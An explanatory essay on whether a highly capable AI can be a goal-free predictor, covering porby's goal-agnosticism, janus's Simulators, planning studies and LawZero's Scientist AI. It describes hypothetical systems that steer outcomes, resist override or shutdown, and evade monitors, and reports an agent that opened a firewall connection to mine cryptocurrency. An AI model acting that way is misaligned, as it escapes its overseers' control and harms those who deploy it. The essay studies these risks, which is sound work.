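# Can a Highly Capable AI System Have No Goals of Its Own?

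## What it would mean for a capable system to have no goals

An AI system can be good at predicting what will happen without trying to make anything happen. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this could still be true of a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Some think such a system could forecast, explain and answer questions without having any goals. Others think that selecting strongly for capability also selects for pursuing goals, so "it only predicts" becomes a less accurate description as the system becomes more capable. The answer matters for safety because a system with goals, unlike one without, has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, both of which help achieve almost any goal.

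A weather model is one of the harmless cases. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), introduces a machine-learning model that forecasts the weather up to six weeks ahead. Its engineers trained it on global weather records from 1979 onwards, holding back the years 2007 to 2011 for testing. From the second week to the sixth, it matches the skill of the centre's physics-based forecasts. At the end of November 2026, it forecast a Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe. The weather in every training example had already happened, so no forecast could improve its score by changing the weather.

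Suppose an operator gives a river-forecasting system control of an upstream dam and scores it on how closely Friday's river level matches its Monday forecast. The system can score well by modelling rainfall better. It can also forecast three metres and adjust the gates until the river reaches that level. If it adjusts the gates to raise its score, it will also do better by keeping control of them and preventing anyone from overriding it before the river is measured on Friday.

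### Predictors, oracles and agents

A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to data or statements. A weather model is one, and so is a language model that has only learned to continue text. An oracle answers questions and takes no other action. An agent chooses its outputs for their results. One system can be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes what a system can do and "agent" describes how it chooses. An oracle that picks its answers for their effect on the reader is an agent that can act only by answering questions. Restricting a system to answering questions therefore does not remove any goals it may have.

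An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The dam system's final goal is a river that matches the forecast, and control of the gates is an instrumental goal. Economists and AI researchers often represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In this framework, a rational agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It concerns only which goals a system has, which is a separate question from how much the system pursues goals.

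Many things produce a good result without aiming at it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. The paper's test for agency is whether a system would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects and it could find that out.

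They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way one time in four. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the experimenter swaps the odds of where the cheese is and lets the mouse find out, the mouse starts going left, so it counts as an agent.

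By this test, a trained network alone is not an agent once engineers freeze it, because it generally will not adapt to a change in what its actions do. The network and its training process together do count as an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce different behaviour. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The result for frozen networks is less certain for a language model, which can read in its prompt that its actions now have different effects and plan differently without retraining.

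Watching a system in familiar conditions is not enough to tell whether it has goals either. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly and the table loses to almost anybody. Only the rule change shows that the searching program alone was, in effect, trying to win.

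### Two kinds of training

Language models learn first by prediction. Engineers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty, the predictive loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

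The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a certain word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and a single alternative follows it otherwise, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that exaggerates the first probability to 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.76. The training text is also fixed in advance, so the model's predictions cannot alter what it has to predict later. But when people use the model to write, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it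 to the text and runs the model again, so earlier outputs become later inputs. Prediction training never scored the model on what happens in that loop.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, and it scores the model's own outputs. The model produces an answer or a series of actions. A human rater, a second model trained to imitate raters, or a test that the code must pass then assigns a reward, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that led to higher reward. A reward can strengthen a choice made much earlier, so training now selects outputs for their results.

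A sparse reward does little to constrain how a system earns it. The pseudonymous researcher porby, in a *FAQ* on goal agnosticism (2023), imagines training a simulated two-legged figure by giving it 100 points for getting past a line and nothing otherwise. The figure might learn to walk, but it might also flop along like a fish or exploit a simulator bug that fires it sideways at Mach 7. Rewarding every movement for both progress and similarity to recorded human motion would constrain the figure's behavior far more.

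*The Scientist AI*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, puts the boundary in much the same place. It holds that a language model that has learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, though reinforcement learning or the software people build around it can easily make it so. It gives the simpler example of a classifier, which has no preference among its categories when trained on log likelihood but acquires one if its designers count one category double. For similar reasons, porby's *Using predictors in corrigible systems* reserves the word "predictor" for models that remain calibrated after any later tuning, meaning that things they call 70% likely still happen about 70% of the time.

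### What "goal-agnostic" means

The most careful definition of a capable system without goals is porby's account of a goal-agnostic system. Such a system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible probability of being that of a capable, dangerous optimiser that resists correction.

A preference is unconditional when it holds whatever input the system receives. A system that steered every conversation, whether about recipes or tax law, towards getting itself more computing power would have an unconditional preference. A language model's preference for strong chess moves is conditional if it appears only when the text is a record of strong players. In porby's account, the utility function that best fits a goal-agnostic system covers only the mapping from input to output, such as from a given text to a set of probabilities.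 Such a system already has complete control over its output, so it has nothing to gain by changing the world.

Any system, even a ruthless one, can be described by a utility function over inputs and outputs that gives the top score to whatever the system does, so this definition could look like a trick of description. porby concedes this and says a system qualifies only if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. That makes the definition meaningful but hard to verify, since the description has to fail even on inputs that nobody has tried.

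It also distinguishes doing something from wanting to do it. A system that performs statistical inference only turns evidence into probabilities, whereas one that wants to perform inference might seek out more computers to run it on, which would be instrumental behaviour.

A system can lack unconditional preferences and still be unsafe, as porby shows with a deliberately bad example. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot outputs whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. The two are combined into a single machine that runs InertBot when a switch is set to the left and DevilBot when it is set to the right. This machine has no unconditional preferences about the world, because everything it does depends on the switch, and turning it on isn't necessarily dangerous. But setting the switch to the right would be catastrophic, and once DevilBot is running, it will probably not let anyone switch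 it back.

This is why the requirement is about random samples. By "negligible" porby means far below one in a thousand, closer to the chance of guessing a passage of text from its cryptographic hash. A language model's prompt works like a switch with a vast number of positions. As an illustration, porby supposes 10^500 positions, only one of which produces DevilBot. (A story about DevilBot does not count.) Nobody has measured this. The argument is that a model which has learned to continue every sort of text can behave in so many ways that a random sample will almost never contain a working plan for disaster. By the same reasoning, a random sample will almost never produce a perfectly benevolent agent.

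However, people do not choose settings for these systems at random. They choose prompts to get capable behaviour, which is where the dangerous settings would be. The definition does not limit how easily someone could find such a setting on purpose, and porby grants that a system could satisfy it and still be fragile and dangerous to use. The definition does offer a safe default, because someone has to do something to get a dangerous optimiser out of the system, whereas a system that already has goals of its own may be dangerous as soon as it is switched on.

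### The predictor and its characters

A predictor can produce the behaviour of things that have goals. If a strong predictor is given the opening of a chess game between grandmasters, it will continue with strong moves and may well beat a person playing the other side. It would make sense to describe the player it simulates as wanting to win. But the same predictor, given a game between beginners, would make blunders just as readily.

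Conditioning means steering a predictor by supplying context that narrows what it predicts, and the agent-like figure that results is a simulated character. porby insists on distinguishing between the training algorithm, the trained model and the character. The training algorithm is not goal-agnostic, because it pushes the model towards a particular state. The trained model may be goal-agnostic, even though a character it produces on request may have all the goals of a person. A similar distinction applies to simpler machines. A thermostat with no setting is trivially goal-agnostic, while one set to 72 degrees is not.

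The characters can still be dangerous. If a user conditions a predictor to produce a ruthless schemer and connects its outputs to the world, the effects will be the same as a real schemer's. porby acknowledges this and adds that a predictor trained only to imitate one particular human would not be goal-agnostic, because that human's preferences would shape everything it did.

The reinforcement learning that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may build one character's values into the model, so that they no longer depend on a prompt. In 2023 porby suspected that this had moved GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading chat models of the time, slightly away from the ideal of having no goals of their own, without doing much harm. He was more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with distant, infrequent rewards, where nobody can say which goals the model has picked up.

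### Where Goodhart's law comes in

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure of what people want tends to become less accurate once they optimise hard for it. For example, a school that drills its pupils for one exam raises their marks faster than it improves their learning. The law applies to goal-free prediction in three places, though its mathematics matters mainly when people use a predictor to optimise.

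Low predictive loss doesn't by itself show that a network has no goals, because the loss covers only the training examples. A preference for some outcome should raise the loss if it distorts predictions on those examples. But a network that only predicts could have the same loss as one that predicts well for now in order to serve another goal, much as Shah's two programs get identical results until the rules change. porby thinks training is very unlikely to produce the second kind of network. If he is right, low loss is decent evidence that a network has no goals, but that evidence depends as much on how training works as on the loss.

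Accuracy after deployment is a different target, which a system can meet by changing the world, as in the dam example. Forecasts alone can change the world if people act on them. *Predictors as Agents* describes a suspicious office worker, Bob, who asks an AI system what his colleague Alice will do. If the system predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The post's main argument, that training would push a predictor towards whichever forecast is easier to get right, has since been withdrawn, but the example still shows that either of two opposite forecasts can come true. Fornasiere and colleagues also see an incentive here, since a predictor that takes its own influence into account could select the outputs that make its estimates come true.

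The law applies again when a user tells a predictor to find whatever gets the highest score on some measure. The measure leaves out things the user cares about, and a powerful search can exploit those omissions. porby expects the gap between what the user specified and what the user cared about to widen as the optimiser gets stronger and its surroundings offer more to exploit. He also expects most people to back off, because the results will be useless well before they are lethal. That is reassuring only where failures appear early and do little harm. The predictor may still have no goals of its own, since the goal came from the user.

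## The case that training on broad prediction leaves a system without goals

Defining goal-agnostic systems does not show that training will produce one. The argument that it will goes back to *Simulators* (2022), an essay by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a hunting animal, but only the animal is hungry. Likewise, a simulated character's aims belong to the character and not to the model.

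According to janus, human text gives a predictor little reason to adopt any single aim. The people in it want incompatible things and often pursue them badly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't part of anyone's plan. When the next token is uncertain, predictive loss also rewards the model for spreading its probability across the options, whereas an agent maximising utility has no reason to act more randomly just because it is unsure.

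*Simulators* makes this case only for a model that is "inner-aligned", meaning that what it learned matches what training rewarded. porby's *FAQ* addresses the harder question of whether training produces such a model, and argues that it does.

### Preferences that depend on context

porby's smallest example is a predictor that learns from the games of two players. One plays chess. The other plays antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. Both have preferences about the board, and the preferences conflict.

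Suppose that every position has one move the chess player would make and a different one the antichess player would make, and that the two games are equally common in the training data. A network that has picked up the chess player's preference and applies it everywhere might give the right move a probability of 0.9 in chess and 0.1 in antichess. Its average loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

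(−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 2 = (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 ≈ 1.20

A network whose preference depends on the game, and which gives the right move 0.9 in both, has an average loss of only 0.105.

Weakening the fixed preference lowers the loss only up to a point. A network that can't tell the games apart does best by giving each move a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. To get a lower loss, it has to use the context to tell them apart.

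Training can get there in small steps. With this loss, each example raises the network's raw score for the right move in proportion to one minus the probability the network gave that move. If the network favours chess moves everywhere, each antichess game therefore pushes against that preference with a strength of 0.9, while each chess game pushes in favour of it with a strength of only 0.1. The preference weakens until the two pushes balance. After that, the loss falls only if the preference comes to depend on which game is being played.

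porby then widens the data. He adds go, then every game at every level of skill, then everything else people have written, and finally computer programs, experimental logs and video. Each addition shrinks the set of preferences that all the sources share. Since most programs have no preferences about the world at all, he expects no preference to survive that applies everywhere. He allows for one harmless exception: a predictor of all humans might keep a preference that literally every human shares. That would break his definition, but it wouldn't worry him.

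This also explains why a predictor of one person would not be goal-agnostic. Nothing in the data contradicts that person's preferences, so training doesn't push them to become conditional. A network that learns only from another predictor's chess moves is a less clear case. porby thinks it would probably still be goal-agnostic if its training also covered a wide range of inputs unrelated to chess. Without those inputs, he sees much more room for unconditional preferences, although he still wouldn't expect a network that imitates chess players to become obsessed with winning.

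The argument applies only to preferences that affect predictions during training, so the possibility of a hidden inner optimiser has to be addressed separately. On inputs very different from the training data, porby expects the network's behaviour to be mostly noise, with scattered regions where it acts like one agent or another. He sees no reason why the agents in those regions would share a goal.

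A capable agent seems to have good reason to remove cycles from this patchwork of preferences, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. Strong optimisation might remove them by producing a single consistent goal, but porby's *One path to coherence* describes another way, which is to make the preferences conditional. An ideal predictor already has a consistent utility function, because the function covers only its outputs given its inputs. It will predict a person making money or losing it, whichever fits the text. Preferences about the world would conflict with its many conditional ones, so porby expects any pressure towards simplicity and consistency to make it more purely a predictor.

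That reasoning covers only pressure from inside the system. If many systems compete for resources, those that keep their resources will control more and more of the environment. *One path to coherence* accepts that a strictly goal-agnostic system would do badly in that competition, because it does not try to preserve itself.

### Wanting to predict well

The network might end up with a single goal that fits all its training, which is to predict accurately. In *Simulators*, janus describes how we should expect such a network to differ from one that merely predicts well. It would steer text towards passages that are easier to predict, try to improve itself, and resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting.

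porby's test is whether the network makes predictions in order to improve its later ones. A language model could do that only by distorting an early prediction. Suppose half of all passages that begin a certain way continue with a recipe, which is easy to predict, and half with a poem, which is hard. A network that gives the poem a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises its average loss at that token from 0.693 to 0.714 nats. This doesn't improve its later predictions, because the training text is already written. If a poem comes next, the network has to predict the poem whatever probability it gave beforehand.

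The distortion would reduce total loss if the network's own choices decided what came next. Suppose the whole poem would add 50 nats more loss than the recipe. Moving a tenth of the probability from the poem to the recipe would then reduce the loss by 5 nats on average, far more than any loss added by the less accurate prediction at the fork. porby draws the same contrast between ordinary predictive training and reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions over a whole episode. Such reinforcement learning allows for a network that has the goal of predicting well, while ordinary predictive loss penalises the first step towards one.

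However, training text is fixed only within one round of training. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* points out that a chatbot's explanation can spread into papers and blogs, and from there into the next model's training data. Similarly, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it.

However, losses at later tokens do affect how a network handles earlier ones. At each token, the network computes lists of numbers called activations, which it can read again at later tokens. If the losses at successive tokens are ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, training adjusts the computation at token i to reduce the sum ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ. The later terms favor computing information that will be useful at later tokens, even if it does not help predict the next one.

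Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much networks compute in advance for later predictions. They compared ordinary networks with "myopic" ones, for which they blocked the training signal from later losses. In an artificial task, a network read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to add up the sines of multiples of the previous ten. In one version it had to do this only 1% of the time, so there was a 90% chance it would never need a given sine. The ordinary network still learned to compute the sines in advance. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answered zero.

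In ordinary language the effect was much smaller. A network the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A network that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. So most of the benefit of earlier activations was a by-product of predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues also estimated that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary network's next-token loss by only about 0.02 nats. Advance preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

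So training can reward a small sacrifice of accuracy now for accuracy later, and porby's claim should be limited to the predictions themselves. But the sacrifice happens inside the network, where it helps predict later text that will be the same whatever the network does. It therefore doesn't reward the network for trying to change the text.

### How far models plan ahead

Preparing for later words can amount to planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that leads it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the word that comes after it.

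Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on prompts where the choice between "a" and "an" depended on a word the model had yet to write, such as "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters got "an" right more than 80% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features for the planned word, "an" became less likely, so those features were helping to choose the article.

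Longer plans were rarer. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the larger Qwen-3 models often represented the rhyme sound before they began the second line, but they seldom used it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which, after a line ending in "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" helped determine both the rhyme and the words before it.

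A model can contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on couplets. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between the smaller Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so this kind of planning depends on more than size.

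This planning does not require a desire to predict well. People who write "an" usually have the next word in mind already, so a network that represents that word will predict "an" better. A network that wanted easy predictions would choose "an" more often than people do, since fewer words can follow it, and prediction training would penalise that.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on fixed text may even weaken the pressure to plan, because the text supplies the right token after every mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may strengthen that pressure, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. This supports porby's contrast between the two kinds of training, though Hanna and Ameisen did not test their hypothesis.

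### Dense and sparse signals

Many different networks could have the same low loss, and some of them might have goals, but porby expects training to find a predictor without goals because predictive loss specifies so much about what the network should do. A sparse reward, like the one for the simulated two-legged figure, specifies far less.

The GPT-2-sized network with normal training had an average loss of 3.28 nats, or about 4.7 bits, per token. A 64-token passage, the length Wu and colleagues used, therefore contains about 300 bits of information that the network had not predicted, while a reward for success or failure carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. Much of the information in the text is noise that no network could learn to predict, but the gap is still large.

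The density of the signal also affects how predictable the result is. *One path to coherence* argues that if early training gives a network a jumble of strong preferences, nobody can predict how they will settle. A dense signal should put the network close to its final form from the start, leaving less room to drift. porby notes that reinforcement learning could in principle have much the same effect as predictive loss, if its designers chose a reward that produced similar adjustments.

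He does not think predictive loss is enough on its own to leave a system without goals. In his most elaborate example, a predictor passes each input through a portal into a simulated fantasy world, where a hero spends years on a quest and returns with a scroll of 50,257 numbers, one for each possible next token. This predictor could be excellent at its task and still contain sentient beings with goals of their own. One of them, a mad wizard, might guess that his world exists to produce predictions.

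Ordinary language models have far less room for computation between input and output, and porby expects training to use nearly all of it for prediction. His argument therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as its training. The argument would be weaker for a design with much more room for internal computation, even if the loss stayed the same.

### What a predictor without goals would offer

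A system with something to protect might benefit from hiding its internal workings. porby argues that a goal-agnostic predictor has no motive to do so, and that researchers' tools for interpreting networks therefore have a chance of working even on superhuman systems. This holds even when the predictor plays a deceptive character, because the machinery behind the character is no more hidden than the machinery for predicting chess moves. His one condition is that nobody trains the network on its own activations, for instance by rewarding it when a detector classes them as truthful.

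A network can be hard to interpret even if it has no motive to hide anything. Hanna and Ameisen note that few studies have yet traced such mechanisms in open models with more than 8 billion parameters.

porby also expects people to be able to direct a predictor's capability through context, because training rewards a predictor for getting as much information as it can from its input. He gives the start of a conversation in which Alice complains that her professor called her laser gun unsuitable for the Collegiate Science Fair, and Bob sympathises. A raw language model will probably have Alice say more about the laser gun. It is very unlikely to continue with Bob trying to conceal that he is a prairie dog. Nobody had to write a rule against that, because a few lines of ordinary conversation imply a huge number of requirements.

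To get the same behaviour from a strong optimiser, someone would have to specify a target that covered everything they cared about. porby says he could not do this even for the advice GPT-4 was giving on complicated social situations in 2023. He also considers a user who asks for a really good recipe and gets a script that launches a powerful AI agent with none of the original system's safety properties. A predictor good enough to write that script should also be able to infer that the user did not want it.

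He expects most attempts to aim a predictor to be slightly off. Slight errors would be fatal in a system optimising as hard as it could, but he thinks people can get a lot of useful work from a predictor without pushing it that far. Simple safeguards would then help, such as several independent monitors that watch the outputs and halt the system if any of them raises an alarm. A goal-agnostic predictor would not try to get past these monitors, though they would be a poor defence against a superintelligence that did.

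In a comment on the *FAQ*, a reader argues that an AI system without goals could cause a disaster that neither people nor any part of the system wanted. An agent with goals has a reason to check the effects of its actions, because a disaster would set those goals back. A system without goals might develop a technology with vast and irreversible effects without ever working out what they would be, even if it could. The reader's examples include self-replicating machines that get out of control by accident.

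porby agrees that this could happen and classes it as accidental misuse. In his view, it would mean that people had failed to condition the predictor into an agent that avoids massive, irreversible actions unless it is sure of them, and that would very likely consult humans first. His answer leaves a large part of the problem in place. If the predictor has no preferences of its own, it has no caution of its own either, so caution has to come from the context, and safety depends on how well people supply it.

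### Concessions and confidence

Later training can undo what prediction training achieves. porby thought the values built into 2023's AI assistants were still partly conditional, because users could find prompts that made the assistants drop their role.

Good predictors also make reinforcement learning with distant rewards, his larger worry, more practical. Such training tends to fail when it starts from an untrained network, because the network almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from. A network that already predicts well succeeds far more often, so it can be trained on rewards that give very little information about how to earn them. He suspected that taking this kind of training too far would produce useless systems before dangerous ones, but he still wanted developers to stick to more constrained methods. His argument is therefore strongest for networks that have only had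 prediction training. For assistants that have also had reinforcement learning, it holds only to the extent that the later training left their preferences conditional.

A system without goals can still be misused. porby writes that people should treat the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In a reply to another reader, he put his probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse.

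He was about 70% confident that there are roughly goal-agnostic designs that could give people strongly superhuman capability in a usable form without immediate disaster. That 70% also covered his prediction that the industry would tend towards such designs because they are more useful. Commercial pressure to build agents could make that prediction wrong.

The *FAQ* also lists the doubts of an imaginary critic, who thinks that instructions to a strong predictor will be too imprecise to keep it from acting as an extreme optimiser. porby was about 90% confident that events would fit his expectations better than the critic's, provided AI development stayed on the path that looked most likely in 2023. He had no proof, and he said that small experiments could not show that future language models would be goal-agnostic, but that evidence that they would not be would change his mind a great deal.

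## The Scientist AI proposal for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

porby expects ordinary prediction training to leave a language model without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, does not trust it to, and wants to build a different kind of predictor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the plan without equations and named the system Scientist AI. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. Fornasiere and colleagues described a revised design in March 2026. In July 2026 came a formal argument, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

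Fornasiere and colleagues model their Scientist AI on a theorist who explains data and runs no experiments. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want the system to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

### Why imitation might plant goals

Bengio and porby both hold that a model of the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor. They disagree about what the model produces when people use it to write.

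People write with goals in mind, and a model that continues their text has to infer those goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the goal need not appear in the prompt. The model may infer that the sort of person who would write this text has a certain goal, and then produce words that serve it. Nobody can anticipate every character a model will produce, because people will use it in contexts that nobody foresaw. Bengio's group calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

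porby would answer that such goals are conditional. But the wish to stay alive comes close to being the kind of universal human preference that he allowed a predictor might keep, and it is the one that worries Bengio's group most. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* observes that humans generally do not want to die and that AI systems have resisted being shut down. porby's argument does suggest a reply, since the training data also include programs and logs that show no wish to survive.

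LawZero argues that reinforcement learning strengthens the agent-like tendencies a model first acquires by learning to predict human text, because it pushes the model away from predicting the whole range of that text and towards behaving as one coherent agent. One of its examples is an incident that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025, in which one of their AI agents opened a connection through the firewall and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency.

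Such incidents support the claim that AI systems acquire goals nobody gave them. They are weaker evidence that imitation is the cause, because the systems had also received later training. LawZero acknowledges that the studies it cites tend to find signs of implicit agency without establishing where it came from. So porby could be right about raw predictors even if Bengio is right about the assistants people use.

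### Recording who said what

Ordinary prediction training teaches a model to reproduce sentences. For Scientist AI, Bengio's group would first put all text through a process called contextualisation, which records measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source wrote certain words at a certain time. For example, a record that Ptolemy wrote "the Sun revolves around the Earth" would be true even though the claim itself is false.

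Whether the claim is true is then a latent variable, meaning that nobody observed it directly and the system has to infer it. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, training forces the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as that person's motives.

For example, suppose a compound is equally likely to be toxic or safe, and a laboratory would report toxicity with probability 0.9 if it is toxic and 0.2 if it is safe. Three independent reports raise the probability of toxicity to

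0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.99

If two of the laboratories copied the third, their reports add nothing, and the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82. Repetition should therefore raise the probability of a claim only to the extent that it adds evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the statement that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, while a model trained on contextualised records would learn more about the people who believe it.

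The same change is supposed to keep the system from picking up human goals. If someone writes about plotting to stay in power, the system has to treat the text as evidence about that person and explain it, without learning to write similar text itself.

Whether this works depends on what the latent variable comes to mean. A network might learn to treat "X is true" as "a well-informed person would say X", which would fit most of the same records. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred, rather than what people would say, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong meaning to show up as a poor fit somewhere, because the same words have to make sense across paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. They regard the problem as only partly solved. When asked after his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power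 Without Solving ELK* which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of these variables would drift (Bengio, 2025, transcript).

### One correct answer to each question

The records serve as evidence for a Bayesian calculation. Every theory of how the world works starts with a weight, called its prior, which falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. Multiplying the prior by the probability that the theory gives to the records, and rescaling so that all the weights add up to one, gives the theory's posterior weight. The probability of a statement y in a context x, given the dataset D, is then an average over all theories T:

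P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | x, D)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but under one a drug has an 80% chance of killing a patient and under the other it has none. The average risk is 40%. Ordinary training could produce a model that matches either theory, since both fit the data, so the model might predict that the drug is harmless.

No computer can combine the predictions of all possible theories, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the result. Its training objective reaches zero only if every answer equals the Bayesian one. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, this matters for safety as well as accuracy, because a system can steer the world only if it has some choice about what to output, and a perfectly trained Predictor has no such choice.

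A second network, the Explainer, generates statements that may help with a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues call these two networks the generator and the estimator. They would tolerate misleading statements from the generator as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally.

Any real Predictor will be imperfect. Neither an untrained network nor the ideal Predictor has coherent goals, so the danger is that a network might acquire goals during training, between those two points.

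### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance is the rule meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals during training. Training must never reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual, predicted or hoped-for effects of its answers. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning. It also excludes subtler feedback, such as saving ten versions of the network, trying them all on customers, and keeping the one whose forecasts most often came true. Engineers who did this might be choosing the version that was best at causing the outcomes it forecast.

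Engineers may still record what happens after they deploy a Predictor and add those records to the training data for a later one. According to Bengio and colleagues, the current Predictor gains nothing by influencing that later data, because its own dataset is already fixed.

Under this rule, the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours one effect over another. It learns to estimate how likely an event would be if it announced a given probability, which is also how the design handles self-fulfilling predictions.

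Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them everywhere turns each Predictor into a swapped counterpart. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its counterpart alike. A process that favoured a Predictor for bringing about one of the two futures would fail this test.

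The example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's published forecast sets the probability of each move, between one quarter and three quarters, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the counter to 10 could forecast a probable move to the right whenever the counter was below 10 and to the left whenever it was above. It would steer the counter without ever giving a wrong probability. But the setup is symmetric around 0. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and forecasts a probable move to the right at 5 must forecast an equally probable move to the left at −5, which would push the counter away from 10.

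The example also shows that the protection has gaps. A pull towards 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry permits it. The formal test also doesn't apply where the prior already treats two futures differently, and few of the futures people care about, such as whether a law passes, have an exact mirror image. Bengio and colleagues concede that the property would be hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour, and they have not fully worked out how the formal version relates to the informal rule.

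Both versions apply to the training process. The trained network may still make more errors in one direction than in the other.

### Leaving the actions to separate code

The Predictor only gives probabilities. Separate code called the scaffold runs any database searches or simulations the system needs, following rules that people write and audit. The scaffold also controls whether each answer is released. To do this, it queries the Predictor for how likely some harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld.

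LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure. Formally, the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a threshold the designers choose. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the 55% figure would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85.

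This guardrail does favor some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the preference is written in code that people can read and change, rather than learned by the network.

### The safety bound

The Predictor that answers the questions also estimates whether its answers are safe, so if it underestimated harm, the guardrail could let unsafe answers through. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns this danger.

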